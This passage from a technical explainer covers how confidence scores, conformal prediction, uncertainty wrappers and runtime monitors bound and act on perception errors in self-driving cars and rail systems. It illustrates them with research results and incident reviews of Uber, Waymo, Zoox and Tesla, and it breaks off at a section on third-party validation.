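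### One output or the whole network

A car can use only the sensitivity of the output it has just produced. For a regulator or car maker deciding whether to approve a network, it is more useful to know how sensitive the network's outputs are in general. *DEM* defines a measure for each purpose. The first, for the car, is the probability that a small random change to a particular input leaves its label the same. The second, for approval, covers a whole class and is the probability that two inputs that differ by at most a small amount have scores for that class that differ by less than a set limit.

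Neither figure can replace the other. Suppose 97% of a network's test crops keep their label under every change smaller than 0.5. The planner still can't determine whether the current crop belongs to the other 3%. A margin of 2.0 for one pedestrian doesn't show how robust the network is on pedestrians in general. Randomised smoothing produces both kinds of figure. The certified radius applies to one image, and the 49% in the ImageNet table applies to the classifier as a whole.

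An average over a network's outputs can also hide the weakest ones. Two networks could both have a mean margin of 1.0 over 10,000 crops, one with a margin of 1.0 on every crop and the other with 1.1 on 9,000 and 0.1 on 1,000. If most of those 1,000 showed pedestrians at dusk, the second network would be much more worrying. "Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions" uses the whole distribution of margins to predict how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. For a robustness requirement in an audit, the share of pedestrian crops below a stated margin, reported separately for daylight, dusk and rain, would be more informative than a single average. Calculating this share can take days without affecting the car, so a developer can use the slow, precise search for the audit and keep the first-order estimate for use on the road.

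## Putting a statistical bound on errors

Statistical methods can bound how often a network is wrong by checking its outputs against held-out examples. A smoothing certificate can't do this, because it guarantees only that small changes to an image won't alter its label. The statistical methods work with any confidence score. A poor score makes the output vaguer or the bound looser, but it doesn't make the guarantee false. The guarantee does require held-out examples that represent what the vehicle encounters in use.

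### From a score to a set of labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose the developer of the illustrative network wants sets that contain the true label at least 99% of the time. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. The developer sets aside 999 labelled crops that played no part in training.

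2. For each crop, the developer calculates a nonconformity score, which is high when the network did badly. A simple choice is one minus the share given to the true class. If "pedestrian" has a share of 97.3% and the crop shows a pedestrian, the nonconformity score is 0.027. If the crop shows a cyclist, whose share was 1.8%, it is 0.982.

3. The developer sorts the 999 values and takes the 990th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n examples and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

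4. In the car, the set for a new crop includes every class whose share is at least one minus the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.95, the set would include every class with a share of at least 5%. A crop with shares of 84%, 11%, 3% and 2% would get the set "pedestrian or cyclist", while a crop with 97.3% for "pedestrian" would get only that label.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Including the new crop's score, there are 1,000 nonconformity scores. If the new crop comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set misses the true label only if the rank is above 990, which has a probability of 1%. The guarantee does not depend on how the network works or how good it is.

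A poor score makes the sets larger. In the simplified network from earlier, every crop has the logits 6, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and the true class comes second in the 2% of cases where the label is wrong. About 20 of the 999 nonconformity scores would be 0.982 and the rest 0.027, so the 990th would be 0.982, and every set would contain two labels. Doubling the logits would change the threshold but not the sets. Conformal prediction therefore still works with inflated scores, but it doesn't show which crops need a second label. With a score that separated right from wrong labels perfectly, only about 1% of crops would get a second label.

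### What the average leaves out

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out crops and the new one is equally probable. Independent crops from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes what remains, so the cards aren't independent.

Driving conditions can easily break this assumption. If all 999 crops come from clear days, a foggy crop is more likely to have a high nonconformity score. If 10% of foggy crops exceed the threshold, the sets will miss the true label for 10% of foggy crops, not 1%. Using the same 999 crops to choose between several networks also breaks the assumption.

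Even when the assumption holds, 99% is an average over all crops. Suppose 3% of crops show pedestrians. The sets could leave out the true label for 30% of pedestrians and 0.1% of everything else, and the overall error rate would still be about 1%. The 99% figure is also an average over repetitions of the procedure with new held-out data. With one set of 999 independent held-out crops, the sets would usually contain the true label for between 98.3% and 99.5% of all crops.

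The developer can calculate a separate threshold from pedestrian crops alone, which gives a guarantee for pedestrians on average, though still not for pedestrians at dusk. A rate of 99% requires at least 99 examples, and the limit from the earlier hazard analysis, one missed pedestrian in 20,000, would require at least 19,999. With exactly 19,999, the threshold would be the worst value among them, so one pedestrian that the network had confidently mislabelled could lead to sets containing nearly every class.

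### Margins around railway signals

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a bounding box instead of adding extra labels. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, using 1,395 images from videos of French railway lines filmed from the driver's viewpoint. They kept the images at least three seconds apart to limit the dependence between them.

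Their nonconformity score was the distance by which the real signal extended beyond the predicted box, measured separately on each side. They wanted the enlarged box to contain the whole signal 90% of the time, so they allowed each of the four sides an error rate of 2.5%. The chance that at least one side fails can't exceed the sum of the four rates, which is 10%.

Before the correction, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes. Adding margins of a fixed number of pixels raised this to 92.1%, and margins proportional to the box raised it to 89.4%. The second result is slightly below 90%, which is compatible with a guarantee that holds only on average. The proportional margins added 22% of the box's width on the left and 21% on the right, and 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom, making its area about 2.26 times as large. A larger box could help a program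 that reads the signal next and needs to see all of it, but it is also more likely to include a neighbouring signal.

A missed signal has no box to enlarge, so the 90% guarantee applies only to signals that the network detected. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) compared a guarantee for detected signals with two that also count missed ones, using 3,414 images from 41 lines. The table shows the average stretch, which is the square root of the ratio of the enlarged box's area to the original area, or roughly the factor by which the box's width and height each grow.

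| Network | Detected signals only | At least 75% of signals covered, in 90% of images | 90% of the signals' area covered on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, adapted to railway images | 1.33–1.36 | 22.8–26.0 | 12.3–13.2 |
| DETR, adapted to railway images | 1.61–1.70 | 7.7–10.0 | 2.1–2.2 |
| DiffusionDet, not adapted | 1.53–1.88 | 9.7–9.8 | 1.6 |

YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins for detected signals because it produced few but precise boxes. It also missed the most signals, so a developer who compared detectors only by these margins would have chosen the one with the most misses. When missed signals counted, YOLOv5m needed by far the largest margins, because a box can cover a missed signal only if the margin is large enough to reach it. Without the adaptation, YOLOv5m and DETR could not meet the targets with margins of any size, because they predicted no boxes in too many images.

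The last column uses conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of counting hits and misses. Here the loss is the share of the signals' area outside the boxes. The developer chooses the smallest margin for which

(sum of losses on n held-out images + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The calculation assumes the largest possible loss for the next image, whose actual loss is not yet known. A criterion that tolerates a signal with one edge cut off gives much smaller boxes. Andéol and colleagues nevertheless think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reduce the risk enough for a certified system.

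### Roads, runways and refuelling

Newer studies have made the boxes tighter, mostly at modest guarantee levels. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on three collections of driving images. Its main comparison allowed each of the box's four sides an error rate of 10%, so the guarantee for the whole box was only 60%. The enlarged boxes contained the whole object in 69% to 75% of cases.

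They compared fixed margins with margins that grow with the detector's estimated uncertainty for each box. On KITTI, the adaptive margins raised the average overlap between enlarged and true boxes from 75.0% to 80.4%. When the researchers halved the permitted error for each side and added label sets, 88% of KITTI boxes contained the whole object, but the overlap fell to 70.2% with adaptive margins and 59.0% with fixed ones.

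On KITTI, the researchers aimed for label sets that included the true class 99% of the time. One method averaged 3.46 labels per object, and another, which penalises long sets, averaged 1.77. The detector's own label was right more than 99% of the time, so a single label would have met the target. The extra labels therefore came from the methods, whose settings the researchers had not tuned. A planner using these sets would have had to allow for unnecessary possibilities.

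Margins can also differ by class, but then a wrong label leads to the wrong margin. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore builds a set of possible labels first, then a box with a margin that allows for every label in the set. Across three datasets, only conformal label sets or the full list of classes consistently reached the target for both labels and boxes.

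Ries and colleagues also tested a detector trained on ordinary driving images on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They apparently set the margins on part of CODA and measured the results on the rest, and the guarantee held. The training data need not match the conditions of use, as long as the held-out examples used to set the margins do. A developer could therefore recalibrate an existing network for a new city using labelled image crops from there. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a detector is calibrated in one city and used in another.

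Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended the guarantee to missed objects. They set the detection threshold, the box margin and the label sets in sequence using 2,500 everyday photographs, then tested them on another 2,500. With the combined error in boxes and labels limited to at most 10%, the sets averaged only 1.04 to 1.07 labels per object. The boxes grew by a factor of 1.06 when coverage was measured by area, and by about 1.6 when it was measured by whole objects. But avoiding missed objects required such a low detection threshold that an average photograph still had 19 to 26 boxes, and in a car every surplus box is a possible false alarm.

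A runway detector's box must contain the whole runway because the next stage of the landing system has to locate the runway's corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* reports average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side and a stretch of 1.11 to 1.16. The resulting boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, against a target of only 70%. A system that cuts off about one runway in four is far from ready to guide a landing, and these results don't show that a strict guarantee could be met with similarly small margins.

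Exchangeability is also hard to achieve with flight data. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) sets error margins for a camera that helps an aircraft dock with a refuelling hose. The researchers acknowledge that their data are not exchangeable, because samples from one run depend on each other and the controller and flight conditions later change. They kept a random 10% of the samples from each of seven runs to weaken the dependence. On one further flight, margins of 8 to 12 centimetres contained the true error in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%, against a target of 90%. The agreement is encouraging, but because samples from the same flight depend on each other, the result is closer to one test than to 790 independent tests.

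### Error rates for each driving condition

An uncertainty wrapper sits outside the network and estimates the network's error rate using information such as rain, darkness or the vehicle's position. Kläs and others at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, developed the method. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines the wrapper's output as an upper bound on the chance that a label is wrong, at a confidence level the developer chooses.

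A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, sorts labelled examples into groups with similar error rates. The wrapper then counts the errors in each group and adds an allowance for chance. The table shows the results for the illustrative network, using invented numbers and assuming the crops are independent.

| Condition | Crops | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
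|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 1.3% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 4% |
| Fog | 50 | 2 | 4% | 12% |

The network did only slightly worse in fog than in rain, but the bound is three times as high because the developer tested so few foggy crops. A car that used the bound would be more cautious in fog until someone collected more data. A separate check detects use outside the intended scope, for example when GPS shows that a car designed for German traffic signs has left Germany.

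Engineers can read the tree and object to a question that makes no sense, which they can't do with a network's weights. But every crop in a group gets the same estimate, so the wrapper in the table couldn't pick out the 50 wrong labels in clear daylight. It can be used alongside a score that ranks individual outputs, but not instead of one. The tree's boundaries are also abrupt, so slightly heavier rain can move a crop into a group with a much higher bound.

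*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to sequences, because a car sees a traffic sign many times as it approaches. Suppose three images of a sign get the same label, with error probabilities of 20%, 10% and 2%. Multiplying them gives 0.04%, which is right only if the errors are independent. Taking the smallest gives 2%, but this tends to select the most overconfident estimate. Taking the largest gives 20%, which loses the benefit of having three images.

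Their wrapper instead gives the tree four facts about the sequence: the number of images, the share whose individual label matches the combined label, the number of different labels that have appeared, and the total certainty of the matching images. The tree can then learn from data how much weight to give repeated agreement.

The study tested this on 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images, with about 30 images in each. It added artificial rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects in combinations based on weather records and street locations. Combining the images made the labels more accurate, and information about the sequence improved the uncertainty estimates. No series was used for both calibration and testing. But the calibration data held only 392 original series, each copied 28 times with different defects, so a bound that treated each copy as a new sign would be too tight.

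### Weighting errors by how often conditions occur

An error rate for the whole vehicle also depends on how often it meets each condition. A profile of use records these frequencies, which gives

error rate in use = sum over conditions of (share of use × error rate in that condition)

The overall error rate on the crops in the table is 1.4%, largely because most of them show clear daylight. On a coastal route with 70% clear daylight, 20% rain and 10% fog, the rate would be 1.7%. Replacing the measured error rates with their upper bounds raises this to 2.9%, of which fog accounts for 1.2 percentage points. If the developer tested 1,000 foggy crops and again found 4% errors, the fog bound would drop to about 5% and the total to 2.2%. The calculation shows where further testing would help most. Each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence that all three hold could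 be as low as 85%.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that a reliability estimate for a neural network isn't convincing without evidence of robustness. They combine robustness tests, which cover the inputs around each test image, with a profile of use, which gives more weight to the inputs the system will meet most often. A network that fails only on images no camera will record could then count as more reliable than one that fails on common images.

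The regions are hard to define. Even dividing each of a small crop's 12,288 pixel values into just "dark" and "bright" would create far more regions than anyone could test. The developer therefore has to describe the images with a few properties, such as weather, distance and object type, and assume that the error rate is fairly even within each region. The averages would hide any group of failures that these properties don't capture, such as failures on pedestrians pushing prams. The profile can also be wrong or go out of date, for instance when an operator adds a night service.

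### Obstacle detection for freight trains

A statistical bound on one network's errors can be used in a risk calculation for a whole system. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) does this for slow freight trains that run without staff on board. Its five-step assessment begins with single detection channels and ends with three independent two-channel modules whose results go to a voter. The paper estimates the remaining risk of misclassification statistically, both for convolutional networks and for conventional image-processing software. It then uses stochastic model checking to calculate the probability that the design reaches a dangerous state.

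They conclude that high confidence in the obstacle detection is possible, despite realistic uncertainties in the machine learning. Such a design can be much more reliable than each of its modules. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of three modules misses one obstacle in 100, and the train proceeds only if all three report a clear track. If the misses are independent, the train fails to detect one obstacle in a million. To support the figure of one in 100 with 95% confidence, the developer could test each module on 299 independent obstacles, and the module would have to detect them all.

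The result depends almost entirely on the modules failing independently. If one obstacle in 1,000 appears in fog so thick that no module can detect it, the system misses at least one in 1,000, however well the modules work in clear air. Modules with different sensors and software should share fewer weaknesses, but the developer still has to test for shared failures directly. Testing each module on 299 obstacles is not enough to reveal a shared failure that affects one obstacle in 1,000. Using three modules also increases false alarms, because any one of them can stop the train.

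### How much testing a small error rate needs

Without an assumption of independent modules, the developer has to test the complete system, and the amount of testing grows quickly. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below p with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough decisions to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

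To bound the error rate at one in a million, n must be about three million. At ten decisions a second, the test takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks for one car. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million decisions. The illustrative network gets one crop in 50 wrong, so a bound of one in a million could only apply to a much rarer event, such as the whole system failing to detect a pedestrian.

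The 83 hours are far too few, because successive frames aren't independent. Suppose each object stays in view for five seconds and the network's 50 labels for it are either all right or all wrong. Those 50 labels amount to one test, and three million tests take about 4,200 hours. If the claim concerns pedestrians and the car meets 20 an hour, as in the earlier hazard analysis, three million tests take 150,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would have to run for just over six months without a failure.

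Real labels are neither fully independent nor identical from frame to frame, so the true requirement lies between these extremes. Keeping one frame in 50 would make the remaining frames more independent, but it would not add any pedestrians to the data. Separate encounters can also be related, because a car that drives the same streets every day meets some of the same people in the same coats, and a test that ends in August includes no encounters in snow.

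The camera's own limit of one missed pedestrian in 20,000 is easier to demonstrate. Doing so takes about 60,000 independent encounters without a miss, or 3,000 hours of driving. The result applies only to the version of the network in the test cars. Retraining can change any of the network's answers, so the developer can't simply add the old hours to the new ones.

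## Connecting the score to what the vehicle does

A bound on the network's error rate makes a car safer only if the car behaves differently when an output is doubtful. The developer has to decide which scores should trigger a reaction, how long the car may wait for more evidence, and what it should do next. In some of the road incidents below, the car had detected the hazard and still drove on.

### Choosing when to react

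The right threshold depends on the response it triggers. Let p be the probability that someone is standing in the car's path. Braking hard has the lower expected cost if

p × cost of hitting a person > (1 − p) × cost of braking for nothing

Suppose the developer counts hitting a person as 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop. The car should then brake hard whenever p is above about 0.1%. If gentle slowing is a tenth as bad as a hard stop and prevents half the harm, it is better than doing nothing once p is above 0.02%. The car should therefore slow gently first, then brake hard if p keeps rising. The ratio of 1,000 is a judgement that no test can supply. The rule also needs accurate probabilities near zero, where few test sets contain enough examples to check them.

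A score that hovers around a single threshold would make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly. Using two thresholds prevents this. For example, the car might switch to cautious driving when the score for an object ahead falls below 0.6 and return to normal driving only when the score rises above 0.8.

The car can also wait for several crops to agree. Suppose the monitor wrongly rejects 2% of crops, and the car reacts only if the monitor rejects at least three of the last five. If the rejections were independent, the car would react wrongly to about one group of five in 13,000, though runs of false rejections make the real improvement smaller. Waiting for a third rejection also delays the reaction by at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

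Averaging confidence scores over time can hide rapid changes in the network's output that would be a useful warning. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that detects flickering, on the principle that a real object shouldn't keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. A label that keeps changing is suspicious for the same reason, even if every score is high. A developer who smooths the scores should also count how often the label changes.

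The time available to react depends mostly on speed. Suppose the network can first recognise a pedestrian at 30 metres and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The braking distance is speed² / (2 × deceleration), or 13.8 metres at 50 km/h. The remaining 16.2 metres leave 1.2 seconds for the network, the monitor, the planner and the brakes to react. At 30 km/h, the car needs only 5 metres to brake and has 3 seconds to react. Slowing down early in doubtful conditions leaves time for slower and better checks.

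### A monitor inside or outside the network

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, where the network is trained to estimate its own uncertainty, from external ones, which run as separate software. Training the network to perform its task and monitor itself at the same time can improve performance on a particular task, but any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole network. A separate safety team can develop an external monitor later and is less likely to repeat the network developers' assumptions.

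A completely independent monitor, which examines only the camera image, can detect water drops or unusual light. But because it has no information about the network, it can't predict which ordinary images the network will get wrong. A monitor that uses the network's internal values has a better chance of finding those errors, but like the network, it can't distinguish objects that produce the same internal values.

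A second sensor avoids that problem for some errors. Lidar can show that something solid stands where the network found only "background", but it helps much less in telling a pedestrian from a cyclist. Developers can also combine monitors, and one aircraft-taxiing system in the survey used four.

### From a warning to a response

The least disruptive response to low confidence is to look for a better answer. The car can consult a backup sensor or process part of the image at higher resolution. It can also use a broader class, such as "vehicle" when the choice between "car" and "truck" is uncertain, as Ferreira and colleagues suggest. The illustrative network could likewise output "person" when it cannot distinguish "pedestrian" from "cyclist", and the planner would leave room for both kinds of movement.

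If the doubt remains, the car can slow down and keep a larger distance from the object without identifying it. A driverless car can also ask a remote employee for guidance. That takes time and a working data connection, so it works better when the car has already stopped than when it is approaching an obstacle.

The last resort is to stop safely. A hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a live lane, but the car has to rely on its doubtful perception to get there. Some designs switch to a simpler controller when they detect unsafe behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues consider this hard to apply to perception, because few simple controllers can locate people and vehicles without a neural network.

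### When alarms become a hazard

Each of these responses can cause harm if the alarm is false. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind, and a driver who is warned every few minutes will learn to ignore the warnings. A stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. In July 2026, the top US road-safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

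Cars in a fleet also share software, so one unusual condition can stop many of them at once. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* mentions that robotaxis halted in San Francisco traffic during power cuts in December and caused gridlock. The article gives no technical cause, so the episode is not evidence that a confidence monitor overreacted, but it shows why a developer has to test a "safe" stop for the whole fleet as well as for a single car.

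Designers may respond to false alarms by making the car wait before it acts. Uber did this in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Giving the planner the uncertainty

A planner can also use uncertainty continuously, without waiting for an alarm. Shah and colleagues tested this in nuPlan, a public benchmark that simulates driving from recorded scenes. They connected the same planner to each of two networks that predict where other road users will go. Trajectron++ uses the road users' positions and movements. HAICU has the same basic design but also accepts the probability that a road user belongs to each class, such as 60% pedestrian and 40% cyclist. A third version of the system used neither network and assumed that everyone would keep their current speed and direction.

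Each prediction consists of several possible paths with an uncertainty around each. The planner has to keep the car outside an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, plus a margin for the size of both vehicles:

half-width of the ellipse = √(−2 ln(1 − chosen probability)) × standard deviation

For a two-dimensional Gaussian position estimate, the 95% confidence ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations from its centre along each axis, so a standard deviation of 0.5 metres gives a half-width of 1.2 metres. The car drives too cautiously if the network's uncertainty estimate is too large, and passes too close to obstacles if it is too small.

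The simulated traffic reacted to the car. The table shows nuPlan's overall score, which is better when higher, and two of its components.

| | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, predicting 3 seconds ahead | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Overall score, predicting 8 seconds ahead | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress along the route, 8 seconds | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
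| Time to collision, 8 seconds | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |

The overall scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over the simple baseline could be.

The main limitation is that nuPlan contains no class probabilities. Shah and colleagues trained both networks on another dataset that includes them, but HAICU had none to use in the simulated drives. The experiment therefore can't show that live class probabilities improve driving. At most, it shows that a network trained with them gave the planner more useful predictions.

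Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to better-calibrated predictions. HAICU assigned more probability than Trajectron++ to what happened, but at eight seconds both networks had an ECE of 0.13. The simple baseline assigned by far the least probability to what happened, yet the vehicle drove better with it than with Trajectron++. The researchers note that many nuPlan scenes involve nearly constant speeds, which would favour the baseline.

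Shah and colleagues also multiplied the predicted variances by factors from a quarter to five. For HAICU, a factor of one third raised the overall score from 0.73 to 0.77, which is within the margin of error. Smaller variances let the car make more progress but brought it closer to collisions. Trajectron++ showed no clear pattern and never scored above 0.58. They found that it sometimes missed a plausible manoeuvre altogether, such as another car's right turn. Scaling the variance doesn't fix this, because it resizes the predicted ellipse without moving it.

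### When there is no label to score

In some newer systems, an end-to-end network turns sensor readings directly into driving actions, such as a planned path, with no separate perception module. According to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026), this design is appealing because errors accumulate between separate modules, whereas developers can optimise a single network as a whole.

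A network that outputs a steering angle or a path may never produce a label such as "pedestrian" for a confidence score to describe, so the developer has to define an error in some other way. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a predicted steering angle is always slightly off, so someone must choose how large a deviation counts as a failure. The size of the deviation may also be the wrong measure, because a path half a metre from the one a human driver took could be safe, while a path ten centimetres away could clip a cyclist. The probability that a path leads to a collision would be more useful for planning, but estimating it requires a simulation or a separate model of the surroundings.

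Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because a network that gives equal probability to passing a parked van on the left and waiting behind it may be choosing between two safe options. A monitor can still use lidar to check whether the planned path runs through a solid object, but it can't compare labels from frame to frame unless the developer adds a detector to produce them.

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, and developers are exploring their use in understanding scenes and making driving decisions. Mammen and colleagues tested five models of up to about 10 billion parameters on four sets of driving questions, then repeated the questions with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstruction. The table shows the effect of glare on 1,117 questions about street scenes, such as how many objects are present. The AUROC values are for an uncertainty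 score based on both the answer and the relevant parts of the image.

| Clean images → glare | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% → 30% | 67% → 60% | 50% → 63% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38% → 30% | 64% → 55% | 55% → 63% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45% → 37% | 65% → 52% | 30% → 40% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35% → 36% | 62% → 55% | 24% → 22% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50% → 45% | 52% → 55% | 19% → 22% |

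If Qwen was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare. With glare, it answered far fewer questions correctly but was no less confident. DriveFusionQA, a model adapted to driving, kept its accuracy and calibration under glare, but its uncertainty score became worse at picking out wrong answers. On questions from French driving-theory tests, the AUROC was 49% to 57% even with clean images, so the score was little better than guessing.

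A method that emphasises the relevant parts of the image raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by about seven points but worsened all three measures of its confidence. It also made each question take up to about three seconds longer, which is far too long for a decision in traffic.

None of the models drove a vehicle in this study. Alpamayo's main purpose is to plan paths, but the researchers tested only its answers to questions. A model could describe a scene badly and still choose a safe path, or the reverse. The results are a reason not to use a model's confidence in its answers to measure its confidence in its driving.

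### Changing labels in Tempe

Incidents on public roads show how perception, confidence estimation and vehicle response work together outside a benchmark. A car can fail to recognise a hazard, fail to detect that its perception has become unreliable, or respond badly to what it has recognised. Public documents often make it possible to distinguish these failures, but rarely include the confidence scores.

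The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car hit her 5.6 seconds later.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
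|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

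Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. By the time she was in the predicted path, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second. The NTSB reports that Uber had introduced this delay because of concerns about false alarms, and that the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. The car sounded a warning and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

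An earlier correct prediction would have left enough room to stop. When the software first chose "bicycle", the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own limits on braking force and how quickly that force could build, not counting delays in the computer and brakes.

Both recognition and response failed. Self-assessment is harder to judge, because the NTSB's timeline gives labels and paths but no confidence scores. The network's confidence in the wrong labels may have been high or low throughout. Either way, the changing labels were a sign of trouble. The system could have slowed the vehicle in response, but it was designed to discard the object's history.

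The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures were among the contributing factors. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which removed an independent safeguard. After the crash, Uber made those systems available again and changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when braking can only soften the impact.

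### Floods, roadworks and smoke

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a defect notice filed in May, describes an empty Waymo car that reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down before driving in. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

The notice gives no probability for the detection. The score may have been too low to trigger a stop, in which case Waymo would need a better score or threshold. Or the software may have lacked a suitable rule for stopping on faster roads, in which case it would need a better planner. While developing a final remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to keep the cars away from roads and weather with a higher risk of flooding, which worked for either fault.

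Waymo's next recall also involved recognition. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones at speed. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced improvements, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The company attributes the later events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

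It is unclear from the notice whether any of the cars had a low confidence score as they entered a construction zone. Seven cars made a similar mistake in one day, which also shows how poorly the assumption of independent errors fits a fleet. Part of the remedy is a graded response, in which the updated software slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter one.

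Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles in July after an empty car drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene in Las Vegas. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, nobody had yet closed off the scene with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote employee instructed it to reverse. The instruction worked, but it came only after the car had entered the scene. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator, mentions both detection and response in its title. The available accounts give no confidence scores and don't establish whether the car registered that smoke had degraded its view. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes this as the company's only such event.

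An earlier Zoox recall comes closest to a reported confidence failure. In April 2025, a Zoox car collided with a passenger car that had approached the Zoox car's lane from a driveway. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) confirms that the recall covered 270 vehicles. thevergetoday, a copy of a report by The Verge, describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction". The phrase appears to concern the other car's movement, not its label, and the copied report gives no confidence value.

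### Tesla's visibility monitor

The US inquiry into Tesla concerns how its FSD software assesses itself. The software drives under a person's supervision and includes a runtime monitor meant to detect when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' view. The alleged defect is that the monitor fails to detect this state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million (NHTSA, 2026).

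The regulator lists nine incidents, including one fatal crash. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the regulator is examining six more crashes for a possible connection. In several of the crashes reviewed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so recognition may have failed along with self-assessment. A late warning would also be a failure, because the driver needs time to look up, understand the scene and brake.

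These remain allegations under investigation. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), partly to determine whether FSD warns drivers early enough to respond. The published summaries contain no confidence scores or alarm thresholds, so they can't show whether the monitor measured visibility badly or used too tolerant a threshold. According to Just Auto, Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine incidents.

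## Having an outside body validate the measure

In third-party validation, an outside body tests a confidence score on data and criteria that the developer doesn't control. It can check whether the score works before any vehicle relies on it. Tesla's software was already in millions of cars when NHTSA began asking whether its visibility monitor works.

### What independence adds

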